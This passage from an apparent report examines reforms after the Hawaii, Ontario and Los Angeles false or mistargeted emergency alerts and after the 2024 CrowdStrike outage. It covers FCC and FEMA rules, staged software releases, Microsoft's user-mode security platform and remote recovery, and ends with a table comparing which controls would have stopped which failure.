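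The FCC made 11 recommendations. It advised agencies to have "more than one credentialed person" check the text of missile alerts, other alerts that reach a large share of the population, and all tests. It advised software suppliers to keep live alerts separate from test screens and to write prompts that describe exactly what the officer is about to send. It also advised agencies to prepare procedures for correcting a false alert, including on social media. For drills, it made several recommendations, including requiring a supervisor's approval and limiting who can change the script.

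Separate screens and clearer prompts help an officer who thinks an alert is a test, but they do little for one who believes the threat is real, as Hawaii's officer did. A second person can catch that mistake only by looking at the original evidence. A second officer who just reads the first officer's message and enters a password may approve an alert about a missile that doesn't exist.

Hawaii changed its procedures before federal rules were in place. The Hawaii Department of Defense's *FAQs Related to the Ballistic Missile False Alert* (2018) lists a two-person rule for both tests and real missile alerts. The state agency also prepared correction messages, put supervisors in charge of drills and suspended all missile drills. Hara recommended building the two-person rule into the software and using different colours for tests and real alerts. Software enforcement matters because a written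 rule can lapse on a quiet shift, as Hawaii's earlier practice had.

### The FCC's order of July 2018

The FCC adopted its order six months after the false alert but had proposed most of it in January 2016, so the order addresses Hawaii's failure poorly.

The first part of the FCC's order made realistic tests easier. Every EAS message contains a code for the type of event, such as a tornado. Using a real event's code in a test had required a waiver from the FCC, and stations had asked for more than 150 waivers since 2009. The order allows these live-code tests without a waiver if the organiser tells the public beforehand, coordinates with stations and emergency services, and says in the message that it is a test. Each originator may run two a year.

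There is a good case for testing with live alert codes. In 2016, a live tsunami-code test showed officials in Alaska that the system was failing to deliver some messages to the areas they had selected. But a live code can also cause a false alarm. On the older part of EAS, where stations relay alerts to one another, the equipment generates the on-screen text from the code alone. Viewers can hear that the alert is a test, but the screen does not show this, which is a particular problem for deaf people. The FCC encouraged organisers to use IPAWS, which can put the word "test" on the screen.

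The FCC let broadcasters play the familiar warning signal in public-service announcements but banned the real code tones, because another station's equipment might pick them up and send out an alert. Broadcasters can instead use a FEMA recording that sounds similar but doesn't trigger an alert.

The order's second part, on authentication, requires stations to configure their equipment to reject Common Alerting Protocol messages that "contain an invalid digital signature". A digital signature is a code that shows who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. The FCC did not require every message to have one, because some state and local systems could not produce them, so a forged message with no signature may still get through. Stations' equipment must also check that an alert has not expired and does not begin more than 15 minutes in the future. According to the Federal Register (2018),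 the signature and timing rules took effect on 12 August 2019.

The third part requires a station or cable system to email the FCC within 24 hours of discovering that it has sent a false alert. If it never discovers the error, it has no duty to report. The FCC expected about 290 reports a year, each taking 15 minutes, at a total cost of $11,600.

None of these rules would have stopped Hawaii's alert. It came from an authorized agency and carried a valid time, and the signature rule is meant to catch forged alerts. The reporting duty takes little effort and may reveal patterns, but it applies to stations rather than to agencies like Hawaii's, and stations know the least about why an agency made a mistake.

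### What Congress required

Congress addressed the originators of public alerts in section 1756 of the defence authorisation act for 2020, which became law on 20 December 2019. The section appears in the U.S. Code's *Integrated public alert and warning system* (2020).

#### Missile alerts

From 18 April 2020, the authority to warn the public of a missile aimed at a state "shall reside primarily with the Federal Government". The Secretary of Homeland Security could delegate it to a state or local body only after reporting to Congress, within 180 days of the act, that federal alerts were not feasible or not in the interest of national security. Senator Brian Schatz's office had written in *National Defense Bill Passes With Schatz Legislation To Improve Emergency Alert System* that the Senate's version gave the federal government "sole responsibility", which is stronger than the final law's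 "primarily".

Moving this authority makes sense because a state has no missile-tracking system of its own. The job of Hawaii's officers was to relay what the military told them by phone, and someone can mishear the message at each relay. A missile from North Korea would reach Hawaii in roughly 20 minutes, so removing a relay also gives people more time to find shelter.

The act changes who has the legal authority, but that does not by itself stop an officer from typing the same words again. Hawaii sent its alert as a Civil Danger Warning, a general category that agencies use for many threats, so IPAWS could not have identified it as a missile alert from the category alone. The act ordered a study of a separate category for missiles. If only federal officials could use that category, IPAWS could block anyone else who selected it, but not someone who described a missile under a general category.

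#### Minimum requirements for originators and software

FEMA had until 20 December 2020 to develop minimum requirements for the state, tribal and local governments that use IPAWS. The requirements must include protocols that either allow or prohibit alerts started by "a single authorized or unauthorized individual". This wording lets FEMA permit alerts by one person, although it is often read as a two-person rule. The requirements must also cover how to test software "without accidentally initiating an alert", how to cancel an alert, what to tell the public after a false one, and how to train and recertify staff each year.

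The act's software requirements go further than the US rules for brokers. FEMA must have a process for certifying developers, and developers must give FEMA each version of their software for testing before any government first uses it. This resembles the check that Knight skipped, except that an outside body would run it.

The act works through FEMA's agreements with originators and contains no fines. Agreements made 60 days or more after FEMA issues the requirements must meet them, and FEMA must review existing agreements. FEMA's obvious sanction is to cut off an agency that does not comply, but people in that area might then miss a real warning, so agencies may not take the threat very seriously.

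#### Reports of false alerts

When a state, tribal or local official sends a false alert, FEMA must report to Congress within 15 days on its cause, its effects and any attempt to limit the harm. The act does not define a false alert. Hawaii's plainly was one, but it is less clear whether a genuine warning that reaches the wrong people counts.

The defence authorisation act for 2021 required the FCC to create a way for FEMA and for state, tribal and local governments to report false alerts to it. The FCC did this in an order later that year but made the reports voluntary. A radio station that repeats a county's false alert must tell the FCC within a day of discovering the error, but the county that wrote the alert does not have to report it. The FCC's traditional power over stations explains the difference, although the county has the information that investigators need most.

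The main proposals after Hawaii ended up with very different legal force:

| Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Federal control of missile alerts | Law since April 2020, with some room for exceptions |
| Second person's approval | FCC advice, and Hawaii's own rule. FEMA must set a protocol but may allow one person to act alone |
| Separate test and live systems | FCC advice. FEMA must require a safe way to test |
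| Clearer prompts | FCC advice |
| Ready correction message | FCC advice, and adopted in Hawaii. FEMA must set procedures for what agencies say after a false alert |
| Supervisor's approval of drills | FCC advice, and adopted in Hawaii |
| Reports of false alerts | Compulsory for stations and for FEMA, voluntary for the agencies that send them |

### Ontario's false nuclear alert

On 12 January 2020, almost two years after Hawaii's error, the Canadian province of Ontario made a similar one. At 7:23 a.m. its emergency operations centre alerted the whole province to an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station, near Toronto, when none had occurred. A duty officer running a routine test at a shift change had logged in to the live system instead of the training system.

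The officer in Ontario mistook the live system for the training one, so separate logins, different colours or a prompt saying "you are about to alert all of Ontario" would have been far more useful there than in Hawaii, where the officer thought a drill was real. A second person at the same screen in Ontario might also have noticed the wrong system, though two people running a familiar test can easily make the same assumption.

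Ontario took 108 minutes to correct its alert, compared with 38 in Hawaii. The second alert, which told people that there was no danger, went out at 9:11. Staff realised quickly that something had gone wrong but were unsure how to retract an alert. The recommendation to prepare a correction in advance had been public for almost two years. Following it would have helped whatever the cause of the error, and it is about the cheapest of all the reforms.

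### The wrong area in Los Angeles

On 9 January 2025, with several wildfires burning around Los Angeles, county staff wrote an evacuation warning for people near the Kenneth Fire, in the San Fernando Valley. They marked the correct area, but at 3:56 p.m. the warning went to phones across the county, which has 10 million people.

Insurance Journal (2025) reported that the coding for the precise location had not been saved in IPAWS. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, 2025) attributes the error to a failure in software from Genasys, which did not upload the outline of the area or warn staff that it was missing. Without an outline, the alert went to the entire county.

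A second sign-off would almost certainly have missed this error, because both officers would have seen the same correct map. In a letter to Congress, Los Angeles County (2025) wrote that it knew of no obvious anomaly on the screen while staff were drafting and sending the message. The error arose after the point where staff could check the message, much as Knight's arose after its checks on incoming orders.

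A better check would compare what the officer approved with what IPAWS received. The software could read the alert back from IPAWS and, if the area the officer outlined was missing, hold the alert and notify the officer. This takes a fraction of a second and works whether the area was lost to a software bug or a bad connection.

Genasys instead added a warning that appears when an alert is about to go to the whole county. The user can still send the alert, which is sensible because a county sometimes needs to warn everybody and a ban could be deadly. The warning is more useful the less often it appears. An officer who sees it only when something is wrong will probably stop and look, unlike the Citigroup trader who faced 711 warnings at once.

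#### Cancelling and correcting the alert

The county cancelled the alert in 2 minutes and 47 seconds and sent a correction about 20 minutes later. That was much faster than Hawaii or Ontario, but people near a fire could have started driving within those 20 minutes.

The original message's wording made matters worse because, Garcia's office found, it was vague about where the danger was, and many people outside the area could not tell that it wasn't meant for them. Naming the neighbourhood limits the harm even when a message reaches the wrong phones. The county replied in its letter that its alerts do identify locations, either in the text or through a link to a map, and that the system allows only 90 or 360 characters. A map link is a weak substitute for naming the place in the text when millions of people open it at once.

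Phones then kept receiving old alerts for days. According to a message quoted in ABC News' *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*, there were no active alerts and all efforts to control the error had failed. The county initially attributed the repeats to mobile equipment sending stored messages as its power returned. Garcia's office later denied that disabled towers were responsible. It blamed overloaded networks, alerts set to last too long and messages without a unique identifier that would let a phone recognise an alert it had already shown.

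The FCC's 2018 rule against expired alerts did not help because it covers the equipment of stations and cable systems, not phones. The county has added the date and time to its message templates, so people can now recognise an old alert that their phones still can't detect.

From 10 January the county asked the state's emergency office to send its alerts, using different software. The county returned to Genasys on 30 January, after the company had tested its changes. Having a second originator let the county stop using a suspect system while still issuing alerts, an option Knight lacked. But it added a step, because the state had to confirm the wording and the area with the county before sending anything.

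#### Inquiries that left the cause open

Investigators have not established exactly why the outline went missing. Relying on information from Genasys, the county traced the fault to version 2 of the software's user interface. But Genasys could not reproduce the error, and it told Garcia's office that a network disruption was probably responsible. In a public statement, the company described a breakdown in targeting within "a complex environment of rapidly evolving conditions, overlapping systems, and high-stakes decision-making". A lost connection and poor software could both have contributed, because networks fail during fires and alerting software should detect when part of a message has not arrived.

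The county had hired McChrystal Group, a consulting firm, to review its response to the fires. The firm's *After Action Review of Alerts and Evacuations* (2025) covers the Eaton and Palisades fires, the two deadliest. KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency* found that the review left out the countywide alert. One official explained that the alert concerned a different fire. The county formally answered that Garcia's report had already dealt with the alert, but that report had left the technical question to McChrystal Group, suggesting that the firm investigate the supplier's account further.

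The certification that Congress ordered in 2019 might have prevented this. A tester with a copy of the software could cut the connection halfway through sending an alert and see what happened. When Garcia's office reported in May 2025, FEMA had still not fully implemented certification for users or software.

### The cost of a late warning

The same fires also showed the danger of delay. The Eaton and Palisades fires killed more than 30 people, and McChrystal Group found that outdated policies and staff shortages had delayed evacuation alerts. Issuing an evacuation order took 20 to 30 minutes, according to the International Fire and Safety Journal's *Five lessons from the Los Angeles wildfire report on emergency alerts*.

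Much of that time is spent before anyone opens the alerting software. A commander near the fire decides which zones to evacuate and passes the request through a dispatcher or a county representative to the alerting staff, who write and send the message. Commanders may have other urgent work. OPB's *LA County response to deadly fires slowed by lack of resources* (2025) quotes the reviewers as saying that rescuing residents complicated responders' efforts to keep overall control in the field.

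Having a second trained person check the message adds about 2% to a 25-minute process if that person is already in the room and needs 30 seconds to read it, but 40% if the county has to spend ten minutes waking someone at home. The same rule can therefore cause little delay in a large city and a dangerous delay in a small county with one officer on the night shift. Many places cannot easily hire another person, and the Congressional Research Service notes that smaller ones may be unable to afford even the software and staff needed to use IPAWS. In 2020 local originators covered only about 70% of the US population, and officials elsewhere had to ask the state to send an alert for them.

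The balance also depends on how often an alert is genuine. A check is worth having if:

harm from the false alerts it prevents > number of true alerts it delays × minutes of delay × harm per minute

So far no missile alert has been true, and a false one frightens an entire state, so a quick check by a second person is easy to justify. It is harder to justify for evacuation warnings. Los Angeles County sent dozens of alerts in January 2025, and one went badly wrong. Delaying all of them by ten minutes to try to prevent that error would probably have done more harm than good, especially since the second person wouldn't have seen the fault.

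The FCC's advice balances speed and checking reasonably well because it recommends a second person's approval only for alerts that reach a large share of the population and for tests, which are never urgent. However, the software has to apply this rule to the area that IPAWS will actually use. The Kenneth Fire warning was local when staff approved it and became countywide afterwards.

Fear of a false alarm can keep officials from sending alerts. State and local officials in Louisiana, Mississippi and Alabama did not use the Emergency Alert System before Katrina made landfall, and the Congressional Research Service reports that some officials avoid it because they fear causing panic. Punishing every false alert severely would make this worse. But too many false alerts also lead to deaths later, because people who turn off local alerts will miss the next real one. Automatic checks and corrections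 prepared in advance largely avoid this dilemma because they barely slow a true alert.

### What had changed by late 2026

FEMA's requirements are the most important unfinished reform. In January 2026, five years after the deadline, the Congressional Research Service wrote that FEMA had "taken steps to develop" requirements for originators, an annual recertification programme and a certification programme for their software. FEMA does offer a closed test system for staff to practise without reaching the public, and its support centre handles monthly proficiency demonstrations. This practice helps with errors like Ontario's, but it does less about software that loses part of a message under strain, unless someone tests for that.

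The FCC has been more active within its own field. Early in 2025 it ordered carriers in WEA to support silent alerts, which appear without sound or vibration, so that people are less likely to tire of alerts. It also gave carriers until December 2026 to link alerts to a map showing where the recipient and the emergency are. In Los Angeles, such a map could have shown most people that the fire was nowhere near them, if it displayed the fire and not just the mistaken alert area.

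In 2025 the FCC also opened a review of the whole alerting system. The FCC (2026) has since described steps meant to make the system more useful to the agencies that send alerts, less burdensome for the companies that carry them and better at saving lives. Success will be hard to measure without agreed standards. The GAO, Congress's audit office, recommended that the FCC set specific goals for how well phone alerts perform, including how precisely they reach the chosen area, and still lists that recommendation as open.

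The FCC's rules apply to stations and carriers. FEMA's requirements would determine whether a county needs a second person to approve an alert and whether its software must confirm the area before sending. Until FEMA completes and enforces them, these safeguards depend largely on the county and the software it buys.

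## Releasing security updates after CrowdStrike

FEMA has a legal duty to set standards for alerting software, but CrowdStrike's witness before Congress knew of no comparable standard for how a security company updates its customers' computers. Most of the changes since the July 2024 outage have come from CrowdStrike and from Microsoft, whose operating system crashed.

### The House hearing

On 24 September 2024 a subcommittee of the House Committee on Homeland Security questioned Adam Meyers, the CrowdStrike senior vice-president who ran the company's work on tracking hackers. The full committee had first asked for the chief executive, George Kurtz, but the company replied that Meyers was the right witness (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2024). The hearing transcript, *An Outage Strikes* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025), also contains the company's later written answers.

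The committee's chairman, Mark Green, asked whether an AI or a person had decided to send the faulty file, and whether such files went to everyone at once. Meyers answered that AI had not made the decision. He said CrowdStrike routinely sent out 10 to 12 content updates a day and had since stopped sending each one to all customers at once. Green said that this change alone would probably have prevented the outage.

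Questions from Laurel Lee established why CrowdStrike had sent the files to all customers at once. The company already released new versions of its sensor, the program on customers' machines, in stages. It put each version through quality checks and ran it on its own computers before releasing it, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates went through none of these steps because CrowdStrike considered them configuration, not code. But the sensor acts on that data inside the kernel, so a bad data file could crash a machine just as a bad program could.

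Morgan Luttrell asked how the file had passed its tests. Meyers explained that the validator checked each rule separately against CrowdStrike's own specification, and that the July file had passed this check. When Carlos Gimenez asked whether staff had broken procedure, Meyers said that they had followed it and that the procedure itself was at fault. Better training or stricter discipline would therefore not have prevented the outage. In Hawaii, by contrast, the supervisor had departed from the script.

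The remedies were not new either. Eric Swalwell, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, recalled that the security company Symantec had released a faulty update in 2007 that also crashed computers. Symantec then began releasing updates gradually, added a way to restore a machine automatically and moved some of its code out of the kernel. In his opening statement, Swalwell raised the question of whether CrowdStrike had studied that case, but nobody asked Meyers about it.

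Meyers did not really answer some questions. Mike Ezell of southern Mississippi said that rural offices could wait days for a technician and asked how CrowdStrike would make recovery easier next time. Meyers talked about giving customers control over updates, which may prevent a crash but doesn't help anyone recover from one. William Timmons asked about compensation. The insurer Parametrix had put the losses at $5.4 billion, and Timmons thought the fear of paying damages would do more than anything else to prevent a repeat. Meyers apologised and described the help CrowdStrike was giving customers, but did not mention money.

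Green followed up in writing about a Semafor article in which almost two dozen former employees claimed that the company put speed before quality. CrowdStrike denied the claim. The company gave no number when asked how many complaints about quality control it had received from staff in the past year.

### What CrowdStrike changed

CrowdStrike now treats content updates as code. Each update runs first on the company's own machines. It then goes to "early adopters", which are machines that customers have volunteered to receive updates early, and then to the "general availability" group. Customers can also delay an update further on particular machines, or refuse it altogether.

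In written testimony, Meyers listed further changes, including tests of every input field under varied conditions and reviews by two outside software security firms. The most useful may be two checks inside the sensor. On 25 July 2024 CrowdStrike added code that stops the sensor from reading past the end of its list of inputs, and a second check that the sensor and the file have the same number of inputs. It then added both to every Windows sensor version since the one released in February. These checks run on the customer's machine after all the earlier safeguards, so they work even if the validator passes a bad file. Comparing Knight's child orders with their parent orders would also have come at the last possible point, but the sensor's checks are narrower because they catch only one family of faults.

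Letting customers choose when they receive updates has drawbacks. A hospital can sensibly put a few spare laptops in the early group and its operating theatre computers in a later one. But each customer would prefer that someone else's machines went first. If most choose to wait, the early group will be small and largely made up of test computers, which may differ from the machines people work on. Troy Carter asked whether CrowdStrike could override customers' choices and push out an update in an emergency, and Meyers said it could not. A customer that has chosen to wait will therefore keep waiting during a fast-moving attack until someone there changes the setting.

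### How a staged release works

A month after the hearing, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and the Australian Cyber Security Centre published *Safe Software Deployment* (2024), a general guide to the method. The guide covers configuration changes as well as code, which removes the distinction between the two that CrowdStrike had relied on. Microsoft, Google and CrowdStrike contributed to it.

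A staged release has six parts.

1. Internal test. The supplier installs the finished update on its own working computers. CISA advises suppliers to cover the variety of their customers' machines, including different hardware, settings, regions and connection speeds, before speeding up the internal release.

2. First small group. A limited number of customers' machines receive the update. Engineers call this a canary release, after the birds that miners once used to detect gas. It is best to spread the group across many customers, because 8,500 crashed computers in 8,500 offices are a nuisance, while 8,500 in one hospital system are a disaster.

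3. Health signals. The supplier decides beforehand what it will measure and what error rate it will accept. For a fault like CrowdStrike's, error reports are a poor measure because a crashed machine can't send any. The supplier has to count the machines that received the update and then went silent, and compare that with the usual number.

4. Waiting time. The supplier leaves the group alone long enough for faults to appear. The machines must also use the new part of the update during that time, or the wait is wasted.

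5. Widening. If the signals stay normal, the update goes to larger and larger groups. CISA suggests that teams may need an automatic breaker to halt the release, since automated systems react sooner than people watching a screen.

6. Rollback. If the signals are bad, the supplier withdraws the update and returns machines to the last version that worked. CISA wants suppliers to write this procedure down and rehearse it. It also suggests designing software so that it can switch off a faulty configuration and keep running.

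The guide gives no figures for the size of the groups or the length of the waits, because the right numbers depend on the product. Suppliers can therefore choose their own, as brokers can under the market access rule, and they could misuse that freedom as Merrill Lynch did when it set its limits.

#### An example with 8.5 million machines

The invented schedule below shows how the parts work together. It treats the 8.5 million machines that crashed in July 2024 as the whole customer base, although CrowdStrike's real one was larger.

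| Stage | Share of customers' machines with the update | Number of machines | Wait before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's own computers | 0% | 0 | 30 minutes |
| First group | 0.1% | 8,500 | 15 minutes |
| Second group | 1% | 85,000 | 30 minutes |
| Third group | 10% | 850,000 | 1 hour |
| Everyone | 100% | 8.5 million | none |

If a fault crashes every machine it reaches and the supplier catches it in the first group, 8,500 machines crash instead of 8.5 million. If losses fell in proportion, they would drop from $5.4 billion to $5.4 million. The 19 July file would probably not have reached any customers, because it crashed ordinary Windows computers soon after they received it, so CrowdStrike should have seen the fault on its own machines first.

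Many faults affect only some machines. If a fault crashes a fraction *p* of machines at random, the chance of seeing at least one crash in a group of *n* machines is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If a fault crashes one machine in 1,000, a group of 8,500 will almost certainly reveal it (99.98%), with about eight or nine crashes. If it crashes one in 10,000, the chance of seeing any crash drops to 57%, and a single crash is easy to mistake for an ordinary breakdown. The second group of 85,000 would then produce about eight or nine crashes. Even if the supplier missed those too, the fault would crash about 850 machines in total. A small group tends to miss rare faults, but these also do less damage, except when a fault hits one particular kind of machine, such as the model that runs a chain of pharmacies. That fault could look rare overall and still close every shop in the chain, so the groups need to include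 enough machines and all the important kinds.

CrowdStrike ran both routine and new tests on the sensor version with the mismatched fields, then released it in stages. The staged release didn't reveal the fault because no content file used the last field until July. CrowdStrike also needed to stage the release of the content files that the sensor would later read.

#### What the waiting costs

In the schedule above, most machines get each update 2 hours and 15 minutes after the supplier starts its internal test. Meyers told the subcommittee that threats sometimes change minute by minute, so the delay can leave those machines exposed to new threats.

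A company that issues 10 to 12 updates a day sends one about every two hours. On this schedule it would have roughly one update in progress at any time, which is manageable. If each of the four waits lasted a day instead, 40 to 48 updates would be in progress at once. The last group of machines would lack all of them, and engineers who saw a crash in an earlier group would have dozens of updates to consider as possible causes.

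It is possible to estimate roughly how costly the delay would have to be to outweigh the protection. According to Meyers, the validator had been in use for over a decade, and CrowdStrike had sent 10 to 12 of these updates a day for as long as it had used them. Ten years at that rate is about 40,000 updates, with one disaster among them:

$5.4 billion ÷ 40,000 updates = $135,000 per update

Releasing updates in stages is therefore worthwhile if the delay costs all customers together less than about $135,000 per update. If a successful break-in costs a customer $5 million, the delay would cancel the benefit only if it let in one extra intruder for every 37 updates, or about one every three or four days. That seems unlikely for a two-hour delay, because the attack would have to be new, arrive within those two hours and get past everything else that the sensor detects. It is much less clear whether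 a delay of several days would be worthwhile. The estimate rests on a single disaster and one insurer's figure for the losses, so it can support a wait of hours but is too rough to set a precise schedule.

An urgent update may justify shorter waits between groups. CISA advises suppliers to consider how fast an urgent security fix should go out compared with routine content. However, engineers write urgent files in a hurry, which makes mistakes more likely, so in an emergency a supplier would do better to wait ten minutes after updating the first group than to skip that stage.

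CISA is wary of customers staying on old versions to avoid risk, because attackers study each new security fix to learn what it repairs, then look for machines without it. The guide advises suppliers to let customers control when they update, but also urges them to make releases reliable enough that customers have less reason to wait.

Organisations have less time to wait before installing security updates. Microsoft's *Rethinking Windows management for modern IT* (2026) recommends installing each Windows security update within three days of its release, because AI has helped both attackers and defenders find weaknesses faster. Microsoft has also cut the default deadline for these updates to one day. The updates are much bigger and far less frequent than CrowdStrike's content files, but they involve a similar trade-off between testing and speed. An organisation that used to watch a test group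 for a week now has only a day or two to learn what it can.

### The dispute over the kernel

A staged release limits how many machines a bad update reaches. Moving security software out of the kernel reduces the damage the update can do to each machine, because programs outside the kernel run in user mode, where a crash normally closes only the program itself.

Meyers gave the subcommittee several reasons for keeping security software in the kernel. From there it can see everything that happens on the machine and block an attack as it begins, without slowing the computer much. It can also defend itself against intruders, who often start by trying to switch it off. Meyers said that one criminal group, Scattered Spider, regularly gains kernel access to do this. A security tool that runs only in user mode has little defence against an attacker with that access.

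Swalwell challenged kernel access, noting that Apple restricts it, which might have prevented a similar outage on Macs. Meyers answered that each operating system has its advantages and that programs can also crash in user mode, but he agreed that a crash there affects only the application. When Lee pressed him on whether security work was possible outside the kernel, Meyers called kernel access "the most effective way" under the current design of Windows but did not claim it was the only way.

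The argument about tampering is a strong reason to keep part of the tool in the kernel, but not to read a new data file there 10 or 12 times a day. A small driver that rarely changes could watch for events and protect the tool from attackers, while a separate program in user mode read the new files and decided what to block. A bad file would then crash that program but leave the machine running. However, passing information back and forth takes time, and the machine may be unprotected until the program restarts. Most hospitals would accept a few unprotected minutes to avoid a ward full of computers that won't start.

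### Microsoft's way out of the kernel

Much of the solution depended on Microsoft because Windows offered security companies few good ways to work outside the kernel. Microsoft met with them in September 2024 to discuss the problem, and in June 2025 it announced a private trial of a new platform, to begin in July. CrowdStrike and seven competitors were among the companies eligible for the trial, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Windows Security Platform* (2025).

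Microsoft released the finished version for Windows 11 on 17 November 2026. Microsoft's *What's next* (2026) explains that security products can use the platform from user mode to monitor activity in files, running programs, the registry (where Windows keeps its settings) and the Object Manager (which tracks the system's internal resources). They can also specify what Windows should block. Windows has recovery mechanisms meant to restore the computer if a product or one of its rules causes problems during startup.

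Few customers can have benefited yet. Bitdefender and Sophos plan to release their first products on the platform by the end of 2026. CrowdStrike's Falcon is due in the first quarter of 2027, as is a preview of Microsoft's own Defender. ESET has promised its product for February, and SentinelOne, Trellix and TrendAI theirs for the first half of the year. WithSecure, one of the companies named in 2025, is not on Microsoft's list.

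These products will not leave the kernel entirely, according to *Security products start moving out of the Windows kernel* (Cimpanu, 2026). CrowdStrike's chief technology innovation officer, Alex Ionescu, said the platform would "augment the kernel-level protection" its customers already have. If Falcon keeps its kernel driver and continues to read content files in the kernel, a faulty file could still crash the machine, so the staged release and the sensor's new checks will matter as much as before.

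The platform also has its own kernel driver. The pseudonymous researcher DbgMan (2026) reverse-engineered it in *WESP* and found that it tracks 45 types of event and applies rules supplied by security products. It can stop a program from starting, block changes to the registry and make file operations fail. Windows checks which programs may control the driver. Microsoft wrote it in Rust, a programming language that prevents many memory errors like the one that caused CrowdStrike's crash.

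This is probably safer than having each company write its own driver, because one well-tested piece of code can replace several. But a vendor's rule could still make a computer unusable without crashing it, by mistakenly blocking a file Windows needs, which may be why Microsoft built in recovery at startup. A fault in the shared driver could also affect the customers of every company that uses it. In July 2024, organisations that had bought a competitor's product kept working, but they might not in a similar failure if the whole industry moves to one platform. Microsoft's updates to the driver therefore need a staged release at least as careful as CrowdStrike's.

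### Repairing machines from a distance

Much of the cost of the outage came from the repair. A computer that crashes every time it starts can't download a corrected file, so at first someone had to restart each one by hand, delete the bad file and restart it again. CrowdStrike then made a USB drive that deleted the file automatically. On 22 July, three days after the outage, it introduced automated repairs, which Meyers said accounted for most of the recovery.

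Microsoft has since built remote repair into Windows. When a computer can't start normally, a feature called quick machine recovery opens the Windows recovery environment, a small separate system for repairs, then diagnoses the problem and applies a fix. In a new outage, somebody still has to find the cause first, but once Microsoft has a fix, nobody needs to drive to a rural office to install it.

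Point-in-time restore returns a computer to an earlier working state. Vargas (2026), writing for Microsoft, announced its general release in June 2026, promising recovery in minutes rather than the hours a full rebuild takes. By July, more than 2 million devices had it switched on, according to Campus Technology's *Point-in-Time Restore Now Generally Available for Windows 11* (2026). Someone still had to start each restore at the machine, so in a mass outage it would shorten each repair but still require a visit. Giret (2026) reported in *Microsoft Releases November 2016 Patch Tuesday Updates* that another option, Cloud Rebuild, was coming to the recovery environment in November.

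Microsoft's recovery tools are on by default for the wrong computers. The computers that crashed in 2024 belonged mostly to airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations, but quick machine recovery is on by default only for home computers. On computers that an organisation manages, the IT department has to enable it. Point-in-time restore is on by default for home users with a large enough drive, and off for managed computers at least until the next major version of Windows 11. Microsoft has reason to be cautious, since an IT department may not want an outside company changing its machines without permission, and automatic repair is another way to send one action to millions of computers. Microsoft therefore lets IT departments approve recovery fixes either automatically or by hand. An organisation that approves them by hand should make sure that the person responsible can still log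 in when its other systems are down.

### Who can require a staged release

The most direct obligation on security companies comes from Microsoft. Members of its Virus Initiative, a programme for makers of security software, must test their incident response plans and follow safe practices for releasing updates. SecurityWeek quotes the requirement that updates "must be gradual, leverage deployment rings and leverage monitoring". Deployment rings are the groups that receive an update one after another in a staged release. The quoted rule sets no minimum group size or wait between groups.

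A condition of membership can be more effective than advice, because Microsoft controls the programme and security companies need its cooperation. The arrangement is also awkward, because Microsoft's Defender competes with the products of the companies it is supervising. Cimpanu writes that Microsoft involved major competitors in designing the new platform so that nobody could accuse it of favouring its own product. The release rules have no evident safeguard of this kind, and Microsoft would judge whether a competitor had broken them.

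The House hearing created no legal duty. *House lawmakers press CrowdStrike exec on global outage* (Office of Rep. Morgan Luttrell, 2024) reports that it was the only hearing scheduled on the outage at the time. Two members mentioned their own bills, but both were about staffing. Green's addressed the shortage of cybersecurity workers, and Tony Gonzales's would create a reserve of specialists to help in major incidents. Gonzales was also troubled that companies had no standard process for releasing updates.

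The guide from CISA and its partners came closest to supplying one, and the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2024) mentioned the CrowdStrike outage when introducing it. But the guide is voluntary, and when it was published, CISA (2024) encouraged software companies to use it but had no penalty for those that did not. A voluntary guide can still have some force if large customers write it into their contracts, because a supplier that has promised a staged release can be sued for skipping it.

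Finance is the main exception to this reliance on voluntary measures. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act has applied to banks, insurers, trading venues and other financial firms since January 2025. They must record, test and approve changes to their computer systems, and European supervisors can directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance. British rules that took effect the same month require suppliers designated by the Treasury to manage changes carefully, among other duties. Under both regimes, regulators directly supervise a security company only after it is designated, however many banks use its products. Neither regime specifies how many machines should receive an update first.

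The European duty to test changes is hard to meet when a supplier sends a new file every two hours. A bank can't examine each file before it arrives, and before July 2024 CrowdStrike's customers had no way to delay them. Now a bank can have a sample of its machines receive the files early, watch those machines, and update the rest later. It has to choose the sample carefully, because testing a file on a branch computer that runs only email reveals little about what that file would do to a payment server.

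## Which reforms would have stopped which failure

The main reforms in trading, public alerts and software act at different points and at different speeds. They also differ in who can enforce them and how well they work when the cause of a failure is unknown.

| Reform | Where it acts | Works whatever the cause? | Faster than the harm? | Binding? | Tested by a later event? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
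| Capital limit linked to orders | Check, limit on spread | Yes, if the error builds a position | Yes | By law, but firms choose the figure | Little public evidence |
| Price and size checks on each order | Check | No, they miss small orders at normal prices | Yes | By law, but firms choose the figure | Failed at Merrill Lynch, partly worked at Citigroup |
| LULD price bands | Limit on spread, stop | Only if the price moves fast | Yes | By law and in venues' systems | 2015 and 2024, with serious faults both times |
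| Market-wide circuit breakers | Stop | Only if the whole market falls | Usually | By law and in venues' systems | March 2020, on real news |
| Erroneous-trade rules | Reversal | No, the price must be far off | No | By law | Knight had to keep nearly all its trades |
| Regulation SCI | Check, reversal, report | Backups yes, testing less so | Partly | By law, but not for brokers | 2024: a fault got past testing, and a backup ended it |
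| Second sign-off on alerts | Permission, check | No | Yes | Hawaii's own rule, FCC advice elsewhere | Los Angeles's 2025 fault arose after staff approved the alert |
| Reports of false alerts | Report | Yes, but they only teach | No | On stations and FEMA, not on most senders | Investigators could not settle the cause in Los Angeles |
| Staged content updates | Limit on spread | Yes, if the first group shows the fault | If the waits are long enough | Company policy and Microsoft's programme | Little public evidence |
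| Security software outside the kernel | Limit on spread | For most crashes | Yes | Voluntary | Too new |

The last column probably understates how often controls succeed. If a limit stops a runaway router at $2 million, the damage stays within one firm and no regulator publishes an order about it.

*Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), by a web engineer, describes a weakness in claims about what would have prevented a failure. The SEC's order lists what Knight failed to do, as a regulator's order should, but it does not explain why those choices made sense to the people who made them, such as why nobody retested Power Peg after Knight moved the share counter in 2005. The post also argues that regulators judge whether controls were "reasonably designed" by the outcome, a standard by which Knight's controls became defective only when the accident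 happened on 1 August 2012.

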